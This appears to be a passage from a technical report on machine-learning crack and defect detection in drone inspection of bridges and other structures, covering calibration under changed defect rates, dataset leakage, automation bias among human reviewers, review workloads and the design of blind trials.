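Bayes' rule separates the effect of frequency from the effect of appearance. If a share π of images contains a defect, then

P(defect | image) / P(no defect | image) = [P(image | defect) / P(image | no defect)] × π / (1 − π)

The part in square brackets depends on what defective and clean images look like. If only the frequency changes, from π₀ to π₁, that part stays the same, and a calibrated score s becomes a new probability p:

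p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

The table applies this to software calibrated on bridges where 0.2% of images show a crack.

| Score | True probability if 0.02% of images show a crack | If 0.2% do | If 2% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.000005 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

The top row matters most for safety. Under the earlier cost rule, the software could clear an image with a crack probability below 0.0001. An image scored 0.00005 meets that limit on the original bridges, but an image with the same score on the bridge with ten times as many cracks has a true crack probability five times the limit.

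A team can use the formula to correct every score without retraining the network. The correction does not change the ranking of the images. The software still finds 95% of the cracks at its old threshold, but if 10,000 images contain 200 cracks rather than 20, it misses ten, up from one.

The team first has to estimate how often photographs of the new structure show cracks. If a person examines 300 randomly chosen photographs and finds cracks in six, the estimate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. A cautious team would use the upper end when deciding what to clear.

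The share of images that the software flags gives a cheaper estimate:

π₁ = (share flagged − false-call rate) / (recall − false-call rate)

If a detector with a recall of 95% and a false-call rate of 5% flags 6.8% of images, the formula implies that 2% of images show a crack. But stains on the new bridge could have raised the false-call rate to 6.8%, in which case the detector could flag the same share of images even if there were no cracks. The formula works only if cracked and clean surfaces both look the same as before, which is hard to know until someone has checked the site.

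### Neighbouring photographs in training and test data

Many test scores come from new photographs of structures that also appear in the training set. The drone in Ghent moved about 0.7 m between pictures, so if each picture covers 5 m along the flight path, every crack appears in about seven of them. Suppose a team assigns the pictures at random, 80% to training and 20% to testing. For any test picture of a crack, the chance that at least one of the other six pictures of it is in the training set is 1 − 0.2⁶, or 99.99%. The network can then score well by recognising that particular crack and its surroundings.

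*Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) measured this effect on driving images by gradually mixing frames from the same sequence into both sets. Each of the first two steps raised the detection scores by more than 12%, while further mixing never added more than 5%. Even a small overlap can therefore cause much of the inflation.

Public datasets can also contain duplicates. *CrackSeg9k* (2022), a collection of crack datasets, left out one set of more than 400 images because they were all generated from 17 originals. It left out another because that set closely resembled one already in the collection.

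Abtahi expanded a test set in the same way. Recall for spalling rose from 67% to 92% after he changed the training data, but the first figure comes from 36 test images and the second from 200, which he had produced by altering a smaller number of originals. His data allow another shortcut. The cracked and intact surfaces come from SDNET2018, a public set of concrete images, while the corrosion and spalling come from a different dataset, so a network could partly separate the two groups by differences in colour or sharpness. Adding intact surfaces from the second dataset would test for this.

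Hebbache and colleagues reported a mean average precision of 0.99 on CODEBRIM, a public set of concrete bridge images. They split the images roughly 70/20/10 into training, validation and test sets, but did not say whether they kept all the photographs of each bridge in the same set. The figure is therefore weak evidence about performance on a new bridge.

Wang and colleagues were more careful, assigning whole spans or sections of a bridge to either training or testing so that overlapping views could not fall into both. But neighboring spans may still share the same concrete, paint and weather. A stricter test would evaluate the software on each of their seven bridges in turn, after training it on the other six. The team should report all seven results, because a good average can hide failure on one bridge.

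*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for medical and applied research, recommends holding out whole sites if the model will have to work at new ones. For software that will inspect only one bridge, holding out later inspections of that bridge would be the better test.

### Results on unseen datasets

Testing on a different dataset usually changes the structures, cameras and labellers together. *CrackSegFlow* reports such tests with one type of network on five crack datasets. On CrackTree260, a set of pavement photographs, the network had a pixel F1 score of 55% after training on the same dataset and 19% after training on CFD, another set of road photographs. On CrackLS315, which shows asphalt under laser light, the scores were 52% and 19%. The scores dropped this much even though all three datasets show roads.

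Part of the drop may come from the labels. In CrackTree260 and CrackLS315, the labellers drew every crack as a line one pixel wide. If software perfectly marks a crack five pixels wide, only a fifth of the pixels it marks match the label, and its F1 score is 33%. The same-dataset scores may also be too high. The team cut the 260 photographs in CrackTree260 into about 500 patches before dividing them between training and testing, and does not say whether it kept patches from the same photograph together.

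Some transfers worked much better. A network trained on CRACK500, a set of varied phone photographs, scored 64% on CFD. The best network trained on CFD itself, with artificial images added, scored 68%.

*Segment Any Crack* (2025) trained several networks on OmniCrack30k, the large collection of crack images, and tested them on three other datasets without further training. The table gives pixel F1 scores for four of the networks.

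| Network | OmniCrack30k test images | Road420 | Facade390 | Concrete3k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 54% | 31% | 69% | 64% |
| SegFormer | 60% | 58% | 53% | 69% |
| DeepLabv3+ (larger version) | 57% | 52% | 59% | 75% |
| Segment Any Crack | 61% | 64% | 62% | 76% |

An owner choosing between U-Net and SegFormer by their OmniCrack30k scores would pick SegFormer, which is 16 points worse than U-Net on façades. On roads, U-Net is the worst of the four networks by a wide margin. An average score across many kinds of surface is therefore a poor basis for choosing software for a particular structure.

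All four networks have an average score on the three unseen datasets at least as high as their score on the OmniCrack30k test images. The later model by Rostami and colleagues shows the same pattern, scoring 62% on OmniCrack30k and averaging 70% on unseen datasets. The most likely explanation is that the unseen images are easier. To measure how much performance a network loses on a new dataset, a team also needs the score of a network trained on that dataset, as in *CrackSegFlow*. Pixel scores also do not measure how many whole cracks a network misses, so none of these results is a miss rate for a new structure.

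### Inspectors' marks as a shortcut

Inspectors often draw around a crack or write its length beside it, so photographs of known cracks tend to contain chalk, pen or paint. A network trained on these photographs can learn to detect the marks instead of the cracks. Kompanets and colleagues called this "the marking problem" in their 2023 study, where most of the photographs with cracks had such marks. A network that relies on them could do well in a test and then fail on a bridge where nobody has found and marked the cracks yet.

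Their 2023 software labelled individual pixels within 512 × 512 pixel patches, and they argued that this removed the problem because the network used only local information. It probably reduces the problem, since the network has to mark the crack, not the ink. But a patch can still include an arrow or a line at the end of a crack, and the network can learn that a dark line next to ink is more likely to be a crack.

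The same study warned that a network that processes the whole photograph could learn to rely on inspectors' marks. Kompanets and colleagues used software that does this in their 2026 test. They chose the 239 test photographs because the marks gave the crack lengths, so every test crack came with a possible clue. They kept these photographs out of training, but the training set may have included other marked photographs. They did not report a test with the marks removed.

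The network's most common false call was a dark line, which suggests that it had learned something about the shape of cracks and did not rely on ink alone. Even so, its 10% miss rate could be higher for unmarked cracks, and the test can't measure the difference.

A team could find out by editing the test photographs in three ways:

- Paint over the marks and leave the crack. If the software loses many detections, it was relying on the marks.
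- Paint over the crack and leave the marks. Any detection that remains is a response to the marks or to the editing.
- Copy marks onto clean steel and count the extra false calls.

Editing an image can itself change the network's output, so the team should also paint over similar areas of bare steel as a comparison. Photographing cracks before the inspector marks them avoids the problem, and takes almost no extra effort if inspectors make it a habit.

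### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

Referral by score would still work on an unfamiliar structure if the software became less confident whenever it became less accurate. The crack and bridge experiments above measured accuracy, not confidence, so they don't show whether this happens. In the closest example from structures, Sajedi and Liang's network labelled the laboratory roof as part of a bridge and reported low uncertainty.

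Evidence from other images is mixed. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection on new kinds of images, describes both over-confidence and under-confidence, which can vary with the object's class and size. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026) warns that factory classifiers can be confidently wrong about kinds of defect missing from their training. *Additive Causal Construction for Transferable and Reconfigurable Cross-System Learning* (2026), which combines images from several sources, found that uncertainty tended to rise on an outside dataset and that its scores stayed well calibrated after temperature scaling. Confidence may therefore fall on a new structure, but an owner can't assume it will.

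*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov et al., 2026) studied detectors for self-driving cars and found that standard recalibration helped on familiar data but did not adapt to changed conditions. The paper's method also uses the network's internal features to measure how close each detected object is to the training data, and adjusts the confidence accordingly. It gave better results on both familiar and changed data. Like other recalibration, it can't recover a crack that the detector never proposes.

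A separate detector for unfamiliar images can use the same idea on whole photographs. It summarises each photograph as a list of features z and compares them with the mean μ and covariance Σ of the training features:

distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a photograph's features are, allowing for features that normally vary together. A team might send an inspector every photograph whose distance exceeds that of 95% of familiar photographs.

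A detector that flags unfamiliar photographs has limits that a better formula would not remove. Harmless blue paint can look very unfamiliar, while a hairline crack on ordinary concrete can look entirely familiar. At 1.5 pixels per millimetre, a 50 mm crack is only 75 pixels long in a photograph of 12 million pixels. A change in the definition of a defect does not change the images at all, and a rise in crack frequency from 0.2% to 2% changes very few of them.

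The detector is more useful for judging a whole site than a single photograph. By design, about 5% of familiar photographs exceed the limit. If 30% of the photographs from a new bridge exceed it, something about the bridge, camera or light has changed, even if most of the scores look normal.

### Preparing software for a new site

A few labelled images are much more useful for measuring false calls than misses. If 0.2% of photographs show a crack, a random sample of 200 has a 67% chance of containing none, but it still gives a fair estimate of the false-call rate. If the software flags 40 of 200 clean photographs, the rate is about 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 26%. Raising the threshold until the false calls stop would also add misses, which the team cannot measure from this sample. To measure them, the team needs defects that people found without the software, for example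 in a hands-on inspection. The test images must also be separate from those used for retraining.

Artificial cracks can make up for some of the missing examples. *CrackSegFlow* describes a way to draw realistic cracks onto crack-free photographs, which a new site can supply in large numbers. Training on these images can teach a network to ignore the site's own joints and stains. The artificial cracks still resemble the old cracks the method learned from, so they can't replace real ones in a test. In a separate experiment, the team used crack outlines from 10% of the new dataset's training images to generate cracks of similar shapes, and results improved for every source dataset. For that version, someone must first find and outline some real cracks.

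**Adaptation without labels** adjusts the network or the images using only unlabelled photographs of the new site. One method, CycleGAN, redraws new photographs in the style of the training images. In *Deep Learning for Crack Detection*, it worked well on the DeepCrack dataset but performed very poorly on 3DCrack, where the cracks are thinner and fainter.

Another method treats the network's own confident answers as labels and retrains on them. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* points out that confident mistakes then become training examples. In crack inspection, a crack that the network confidently missed would be labelled as clean concrete, and retraining would make the network more likely to miss other cracks. A third method trains the network until the features of old and new images have similar distributions. If cracks are much rarer at the new site than in the old images, this can push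 the features of stains towards those of cracks to match the old proportions.

Checking the adapted network without labels is just as hard. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) found that existing methods for calibrating without new labels overestimate accuracy on the new images because they rely on the old data. It proposes calibrating on the new images with a more realistic estimate of accuracy, but an estimate made without labels cannot confirm that the network missed few cracks.

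**Reweighted calibration data** gives more influence to old cases that resemble the new site. Each case gets the weight

w = P(image at the new site) / P(image in the calibration data)

Suppose 9 of 99 calibration defects resemble those on the new bridge and get a weight of 10, while the other 90 get 0.1, for a total weight of 99. The conformal calculation counts a new defect with a weight of 10 as a miss. The lowest limit the team can set is therefore 10 / (99 + 10), or 9%, compared with 1% when all 99 defects count equally.

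Reweighting works only if the calibration set contains cases like the new ones and defines a defect in the same way. Images of concrete, for example, cannot be reweighted to represent stone. To limit missed defects, the weights must compare old defects with new ones, but unlabelled photographs of a new bridge nearly all show clean surfaces. They show how those surfaces differ from the old ones but give little information about the bridge's cracks. *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2025) notes a similar limit in other imaging, where conformal methods need calibration data from the new distribution and so are of little use when it is first encountered.

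**Image enhancement** can recover some of the detail lost in poor light. Wang and colleagues trained a network to restore artificially darkened bridge photographs, then ran the unchanged detectors on the restored images. For YOLOv11m, restoration raised mean average precision from 0.31 to 0.49, well below the 0.77 in normal light. On 200 real night photographs, precision by the same measure rose from 0.12 to 0.25 overall and from 0.05 to 0.13 for cracks. These results are still far too poor to justify clearing images.

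YOLOv8n did slightly worse on images restored with another method, DarkIR, than on the dark originals. Brightening a picture can also amplify noise or smooth away a faint crack. Software should therefore check the quality of the original photograph, because a restored one may look good enough to pass. If the drone can retake the photograph with a lamp or a longer exposure, that is better than restoring the original.

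**Referring the whole site** is the safest starting point when none of these conditions has been checked. The software can still sort the images and mark suspected defects, but a person looks at every photograph. Reviewing 10,000 images takes about 22 hours, which is a modest amount of time for a bridge whose failure could kill people.

The owner can then allow the software to clear images one surface type at a time, after measuring how often it misses independently found defects on that surface. Permission to clear images of the concrete deck should not extend to the stone piers, or to the same deck photographed at night. If the camera or reporting rule changes, or the structure is repainted, the affected images should go back to full review until someone repeats the check.

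## What human reviewers add and what they miss

Having a person look at every photograph of a new site removes the software's misses, but the person will still miss some defects. The hands-on inspectors at Purdue missed 35% of the cracks on average, and a reviewer at a desk cannot touch the surface or look at it from another side. The total number of missed defects depends on which photographs the person searches and whether they see the software's answer first.

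### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Defects it can still miss | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags, a person confirms | Any defect without a flag, and any real one the person dismisses | Nobody, for a defect without a flag |
| Software clears some images, a person searches the rest | Any defect in a cleared image, and any the person overlooks | Nobody, for a cleared image, unless someone samples those images |
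| Person and software read every image separately | Defects that both overlook | Whoever compares the two lists, but only where they disagree |
| Person reads first, then the software checks | Defects that both overlook, and any correct flag the person rejects | The same person, on a second look |

The team in Ghent had reviewers check only what the software flagged. Reviewers saw each candidate in several photographs at once and pressed a key to include or exclude it. Bartczak and colleagues consider this rigorous enough for practical maintenance, but the review could only remove false detections, not find missed defects. A reviewer who sees only flags also cannot tell whether a short list means the bridge is sound or the detector is poor. In tests for the National Academies' *Uncrewed Aerial Systems Applications for Bridge Inspections* (2024), one company's software, trained mainly on cracks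 in flexible pavement, was ineffective on prestressed concrete, which a reviewer checking only its flags might never have discovered.

In the second arrangement, the person searches whole images and may find a defect that the software missed next to one it detected. The third arrangement needs a rule for disagreements. If every finding leads to a closer look, the inspection misses only the defects that both the person and the software miss. If a finding counts only when both agree, the inspection also misses any defect that only one of them finds.

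The bridge-deck framework by Murata and colleagues is harder to classify. Software marks possible cracks on photographs of a deck, and inspectors use the marks to decide where to focus their close-up examination. If they still search the whole deck, they have a fair chance of finding cracks the software missed. But the framework's stated purpose is to have inspectors check priority areas instead of searching the whole deck, which makes it more like the first arrangement.

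### Combined miss rates

Let s be the share of defects that the software misses, h the share that a person misses when searching photographs, and d the share of correct flags that a person dismisses. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss a defect is s × h, and the four arrangements miss these shares:

flag, then confirm: s + (1 − s) × d

clear, then search the rest: s + (1 − s) × h

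separate readings, every finding followed up: s × h

person first, software second: h × (s + (1 − s) × d)

Shared blind spots change these results. Suppose that the software misses 10 of 100 defects and the person 20, but that five of the defects lie in deep shadow where neither can find them. The software then misses five of the other 95, and the person misses 15. If those remaining errors are independent, the number that both miss is

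5 + 95 × (5/95) × (15/95) = 5.8

The table uses these invented figures and a d of 5%.

| Arrangement | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if 5% are hidden from both |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, then confirm | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Clear, then search the rest | 28.0% | 24.2% |
| Separate readings | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Person first, software second | 2.9% | 6.5% |

The blind spots nearly triple the misses of separate readings. In the second arrangement they lower the total, because the two sets of misses overlap. Separate readings are still the best of the four arrangements, but halving the software's misses outside the shadow would lower their combined miss rate only from 5.8% to 5.4%. The other five defects are in the shadow, and finding them takes a new photograph or a visit.

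The value of d is a guess, and it could be much higher when the person reads first, because the flag then contradicts a judgement they have just made. If people reject half of the correct flags in that situation, the independent miss rate rises from 2.9% to 11%.

*Autonomous Drone Assisted Aircraft Inspections* (Mighty, 2023) compared two human inspections of the same aircraft. One inspector worked around the aircraft at arm's length, while another searched drone photographs. On the first aircraft, the inspector on foot found 13 defects and the one using photographs found 21, for a total of 23 distinct defects. On the second, they found 16 and 10, for a total of 19. Neither method was consistently better, and each found defects that the other missed. Many of the extra defects found in the photographs of the first aircraft were on the tail fin and the top of the fuselage, which are hard to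 reach on foot.

These lists leave out defects that both inspectors missed, but the overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how many there were. On the first aircraft, both inspectors must have found 11 of the same defects, so the photograph reader found 11 of the other inspector's 13, or 85%. If the photograph reader's 21 defects were also 85% of all defects, the total was about 21 / 0.85 = 25, and both inspectors missed about two. The same calculation for the second aircraft gives about 23 defects, four of them missed by both. If the inspectors tended to find and miss the same defects, their lists would overlap more and both estimates would be too low.

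### Accepting the software's answer

The formulas assume that a person searches equally well whether or not software has marked the photograph. Automation bias makes this doubtful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) also includes relying on the absence of a cue. In inspection this form is more dangerous than following cues, because a reviewer who trusts an unmarked surface may miss a crack there.

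Mighty tested this on the first aircraft. Two further inspectors searched the drone photographs with a damage-detection model's output overlaid as a grid of coloured squares, yellow for moderate confidence and red for high. The model had raised eight false alarms and missed seven defects. One inspector rejected three of the false alarms and found two of the missed defects, while the other rejected one and found three. In total, they accepted 12 of 16 false alarms and found five of 14 missed defects, or 36% (the text gives 33%).

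Those seven defects may simply have been hard to see. But the inspector who searched the same photographs without the overlay missed only two of the 23 listed defects. If all seven were on that list, this inspector found at least five of them, while the inspectors who saw the overlay found two and three. The comparison is suggestive but weak, because it rests on three people, the Purdue inspectors differed by more than this without any software, and the model's reported counts do not quite fit a total of 23. The inspectors had also never used such a model, and false positives and false negatives were new ideas to them. Training might correct their assumption that a marked area probably contained something.

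Murata and colleagues expect their framework to reduce automation bias because the software draws candidates without giving a pass or fail verdict. They have not yet tested it with practising inspectors, and inspectors tended to follow Mighty's overlay even though it gave no verdict either.

Other experiments found that marks help. Kim, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on Crack Detection in Concrete through Human-Robot Collaboration*, asked six people to steer a small robot past printed pictures of cracked and intact concrete and count the cracks on a screen. When a detector drew boxes on the video, average accuracy rose from 60% to 90% and ratings of mental demand fell from 7.8 to 3.2 out of 10. Each run lasted three minutes. Participants reported only a total, so a false call could have cancelled out a miss.

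Van Dam, Krasner and Gabbard (2020), in *Drone-based Augmented Reality Platform for Bridge Inspection*, tested 28 people in virtual reality. Participants followed a drone's path around a simulated bridge and selected faint patches of dots that stood for defects. They found more targets with boxes than without. They also missed fewer on average, but the difference was not significant for any one type of mark. Since each target is either found or missed, the two results probably reflect one modest benefit that the experiment was too small to measure well.

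That benefit could hide a loss on unmarked defects. The team's *Augmented Reality for Infrastructure Inspection with Semi-autonomous Aerial Systems* describes the marks as 60% hits, 20% false alarms and 20% misses, so the simulated software marked about three-quarters of the real targets. Suppose people find 60% of all targets unaided, and marks raise this to 80% for marked targets but lower it to 30% for unmarked ones. The average still rises to about 68%. Van Dam and colleagues planned to examine whether a mark draws attention away from an unmarked target nearby.

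Effort also affects whether people correct software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which appears to report the same experiment, adds that common performance incentives had no effect. The task was not inspection, but the result is a reason to make adding a defect as easy as dismissing one.

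### Rare defects and frequent false alarms

Laboratory studies of visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Defects are usually far more common in trials of inspectors than on real bridges. The Purdue trial had 70 cracks on 147 specimens, while in the earlier example of 10,000 images, one image in 500 shows a crack. A person searching those images would probably miss a larger share of cracks than the trial suggests, though no experiment appears to have tested this by varying the frequency of defects in photographs of structures.

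Software can help reviewers by flagging images, which raises the share of defects among the images they see. At a threshold of 0.2 in that example, about one flagged image in 27 shows a crack, so a reviewer still has to stay alert through the false calls. Dalilian and Nembhard (2024), in *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection*, recorded people's behaviour and body signals during a simulated drone inspection, with or without an AI that was 80% accurate. Vigilance and scanning efficiency were among the factors that influenced performance, and in each condition certain gaze patterns went with a higher chance of missing something.

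False alarms can frustrate reviewers even if the software reduces their workload. In the pilot by Kim and colleagues, frustration hardly changed with the boxes (5.0 without, 4.8 with), and participants blamed false alarms and a delay in the display. The software by Murata and colleagues did worst on two decks with efflorescence, the white salt that water leaves on concrete. Only 34% and 49% of the pixels it marked on those decks were near a real crack, and the team wants field tests of the extra work this causes.

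If reviewers become careless, a lower threshold can increase the total number of misses. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 flags the last of the 20 cracks but quadruples the false calls. If reviewers dismiss 5% of the correctly flagged cracks at the higher threshold, the inspection misses 1.95 cracks on average. If the extra false calls lead them to dismiss more than about 10% at the lower threshold, the inspection misses more cracks than it did at the higher one. None of these experiments measured how dismissal changes over hours of review, so a team would have to measure it on its own reviewers.

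### The review queue

The time needed for review is

hours = images × referral rate × seconds per image / 3,600

The Ghent pace of eight seconds is for checking a spot the software has already marked. Searching a whole photograph takes longer. Mighty's inspector reviewed 335 photographs in 2.15 hours, or 23 seconds each. At that pace, 10,000 photographs would take 64 hours, almost three times the 22 hours at the Ghent pace.

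Suppose a team surveys five bridges a week, collects 10,000 images of each, and has 20 hours a week for review at 23 seconds per image.

| Week | Images referred | Hours needed | Effect on the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% referral on every bridge | 2,500 | 16 | 4 hours to spare |
| 60% on one dark bridge, 5% on the others | 8,000 | 51 | 31 hours of backlog |
| 7% on every bridge, every week | 3,500 | 22 | Grows by more than 2 hours a week |

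One dark bridge creates a backlog that takes nearly eight ordinary weeks to clear. A lasting rise in referrals from 5% to 7% is worse, because the team never catches up and has about 19,000 unread images after a year. To finish the 8,000 images within the week, reviewers would have to spend only nine seconds on each, and they would probably miss more cracks. Raising the threshold would also shorten the queue, but the software would pass more cracks without review. It is safer to delay the next survey or bring in more reviewers, and to review images of critical members first.

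By the same arithmetic, a full human reading is practical for critical members. If 300 of a bridge's photographs show them, one person can search all 300 in about two hours before seeing any flags, and the lower miss rate is worth that time.

Having less specialised people do the first review is another way to save experts' time. *Language-in-the-Loop Culvert Inspection on the Erie Canal* (Turkar, Dighe and Dantu, 2025) proposes this, based on a test of a four-legged robot in a drainage pipe 66 m long and 1.2 m wide. The robot took photographs at stops along the pipe, and GPT-5, a vision-language model, proposed regions that might be damaged, with a reason for each. A second camera then took close-ups. Eight non-experts and two specialists from the New York Canal Corporation judged the proposals in eight scenes.

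| | Non-experts | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the reasons for the proposed regions | 74.4% | 61.4% |
| Believed that the model had missed nothing significant | 60.4% | 93.8% |

The reported overall agreement of 68% gives the two groups equal weight, although one has four times as many people as the other. The average over all ten people is about 72%. In one scene, the non-experts accepted 71% of the regions and the specialists accepted none.

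Turkar and colleagues suggest that non-experts could vet the proposals before specialists see them, but the results give little support for this. Non-experts accepted many regions that specialists rejected, so their vetting might save specialists little work. The study also does not show whether non-experts rejected any regions that a specialist would have kept. The specialists' 94% records the opinion of two people, and the team had no independent list of defects to compare it with, so it is not a recall figure, and automation bias could produce the same confidence.

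### Designing the review

Mighty recommends that the inspector first search an unmarked copy of each photograph and record any findings, then see the model's output and decide whether to change anything. Mighty did not test this order. Comparing the inspector's initial findings with the model's output would also show how many defects the inspector found that the software missed, and the reverse.

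There is little evidence on how showing scores affects reviewers. Mighty reports that the grid and scores added to inspectors' mental load and sometimes covered the small damage they were looking for. Participants in the pilot by Kim and colleagues wanted clearer signs of confidence, although the boxes already carried a score. Neither study compared reviewers with and without scores. Since raw scores are rarely true probabilities, hiding them until the reviewer has answered is the safer default. The marks can also be small, since Van Dam and colleagues found no significant difference between full boxes and marks at the corners only, which cover less of the surface.

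**Seeding known defects** means adding cracks at known positions to the images, so that the team can measure how many the reviewers find. *Effect of Feedback and Variation on Inspection Reliability*, by Virkkunen, Haapalainen and colleagues, found that feedback on known flaws quickly improved detection among nine inspectors doing non-destructive testing rather than reviewing photographs. For photographs, a team could draw a crack on each of 50 images in the queue, which adds about 19 minutes of review. If a reviewer finds 42, the estimated miss rate is 16%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 29%. Leaving some of the added cracks unmarked would also show whether reviewers search areas the software hasn't flagged. Drawn cracks may be easier to spot than real ones, and the team has to remove them before anyone writes the report.

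**Second readers** can add less than expected, because people may take less care when they know that someone else is checking. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested this in two experiments outside inspection, in which people cross-checked an automated system alone or with a partner while doing other tasks. Sharing the job could cancel the expected gain from a second person. When participants expected individual feedback, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the paper reports that teams then did better than individuals. The same can happen when the other checker is a machine. Gizmodo's *Humans Are More Likely to Slack Off When Working With Robots* describes an experiment in which people looked for defects on circuit boards and found fewer if they believed that a competent robot had already checked them. People might also relax if they read first but know that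 software will check after them. Two readers should therefore work separately and each receive their own results, which can be measured by planting known defects.

**The full-resolution image and its location** help a reviewer judge what a mark means. Mighty's inspectors benefited from magnifying the photographs, but they struggled to recognise missing or badly fitted fasteners, partly because they had no reference for the part's correct orientation. Mighty recommends a map that shows each photograph's position and the progress of the inspection. On a bridge, the map could reveal a member that nobody had searched, like the girder in the Memphis drone video. Bartczak and colleagues suggest adding a detailed 3D model to help reviewers find damage such as large spalls, which their detector handled poorly.

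A site visit is sometimes the only way to settle a doubt. On Mighty's second aircraft, the photograph reader found only 10 of the 19 listed defects, and inspectors cited dirt as one reason. Someone beside the aircraft can touch a mark to find out whether it is a scratch. In the National Academies project, three inspectors who had not been on site reviewed drone images of bridges. They could write adequate reports from the images, but they could not see every side of a part or follow up a suspicion. One noticed a bent cross frame and a poor weld that deserved a closer look, which would have required a second trip.

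The project therefore advises against replacing the inspector on site with a desk review, and suggests reviewing the images on a large screen at the bridge. Nobody can search 10,000 photographs there in a day, but software can put the most suspicious few hundred first, so that reviewers see them while the access equipment is still available. Reviewers can go through the rest later at a desk, where they should have "cannot tell from the photograph" as a third answer. Requesting a visit has to be nearly as easy as dismissing a flag. If a request takes a written justification and a dismissal takes one key, reviewers will probably dismiss some cracks they would otherwise have sent someone to check.

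## Testing a system before it is trusted, and checking it in use

An inspection can miss a defect at any step from the flight to the report, so testing the software alone can't measure the share of defects the whole inspection will miss. The test has to start with a structure whose defects the organisers already know and end with the report the owner would receive. The team should use the same camera, flight plan, model, referral rule and reviewers as in ordinary work.

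### Running a blind trial

Before the first flight, the team fixes everything it could adjust: the software version, the thresholds, the drone's distance and speed, the limits on blur and darkness, and the time each reviewer has. It also writes down what will count as a hit and how many misses, false calls and referrals it will accept. If someone lowers a threshold after seeing a missed crack, that structure becomes development data and the team needs another one for the test. The team also can't test on structures whose images were used for training or calibration.

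In a blind trial, the pilots and reviewers do not know where the defects are. They should not know how many there are either, because a reviewer who expects 30 cracks may stop looking after finding 30. Someone outside the team keeps the list of defects and compares it with the results after the team submits them. The structure also needs plenty of undamaged surface; otherwise, software that flags every photograph would pass.

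Known defects are scarce. On a bridge in service, a hands-on inspection backed by ultrasound gives a good list of defects, but it omits any that both methods missed. Many bridges also have too few defects for a test. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Disruption-free Bridge Inspection Initiative with Robotic Systems*, evaluated drones and other robots at 59 US bridges and concluded that they had seen too few defects and too few types of defect. Most trials will therefore need artificial defects, such as cracks moulded into concrete panels or drawn on photographs.

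Artificial cracks can be easier or harder to detect than real ones. A moulded crack often has an even width, crisp edges and clean concrete on both sides, while a real one may fade in and out under dirt. A drawn crack may contain traces of editing that a network can detect. However, artificial cracks lack the rust stains and white salt that make many real cracks easier to spot, and a network trained on real cracks may miss a perfectly straight slot. The team can check for these differences by including some real cracks of the same width and comparing the two hit rates.

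*Machine learning for NDT in the Finnish nuclear industry* covers non-destructive testing (NDT) rather than drone photographs. It attributes recent progress to software that turns a few real flaws into many training examples. If the same software also makes the flaws used for testing, a network may pass the test by recognising how the software draws them.

### How many defects a test needs

If a system finds each defect independently with probability p, its chance of finding all n defects in a test is pⁿ. For p = 0.9 and n = 29, that chance is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. Finding all 29 defects therefore supports a probability of detection of at least 90%, with 95% confidence. A test with 28 defects is slightly too small, because 0.9²⁸ is 5.2%.

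Allowing one miss raises the number of defects required to 46. To support 99% detection with the same confidence, the system has to find all 299 of 299 defects. The table shows how often systems of different quality would pass.

| Result required | Detection rate supported | Chance of passing if the true rate is 95% | If it is 98% | If it is 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 of 29 | 90% | 23% | 56% | 97% |
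| At least 45 of 46 | 90% | 32% | 77% | over 99% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 74% |

A system with a true detection rate of 95% would usually fail the 29-defect test, although it is better than the test requires. Its supplier will want to try again. Repeating the test is reasonable only if the plan allowed for it, because a system with a true rate of exactly 90% has a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The owner should ask how many trials the supplier has run, including failed ones.

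The result also applies only to defects like those in the trial. Finding 29 cracks that are each 100 mm long does not show that the system can find cracks 20 mm long. An owner can run all 29 trials at the smallest crack size that matters, or use a range of sizes and fit a probability of detection (POD) curve.

Many photographs of one crack do not count as many trials. If the crack is hard to see against the surface around it, the software may miss it in every photograph. A common correction divides the number of photographs by

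1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of photographs per crack and ρ measures how alike the results for the same crack are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose a team has ten photographs of each of 30 cracks, and ρ is 0.8. The 300 photographs are then worth about 37 trials. Even 300 hits would support a detection rate of only about 92%, not 99%. It is simpler and safer to count each crack once, as a hit if the whole inspection found it. The cracks should also come from many structures, for the reason given with the conformal guarantees.

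### Scoring a system that can refer

A system that refers images to a human reviewer can score well or badly depending on how the test counts the referrals. The table compares three hypothetical systems on 2,000 images, 100 of which show a defect. The reviewer finds three-quarters of the defects in the images each system refers.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects reported | 70 | 30 | 0 |
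| Defects referred | 24 | 68 | 100 |
| Defects cleared | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All images referred | 150 | 900 | 2,000 |
| Hit rate if referrals count as hits | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| Hit rate if referrals are left out | 92% | 94% | no result |
| Hit rate after review | 88% | 81% | 75% |

Counting referrals as hits ranks the systems in exactly the wrong order. System C gets a perfect score because it refers everything to a person, who then misses a quarter of the defects. Leaving referrals out of the score still wrongly ranks B above A.

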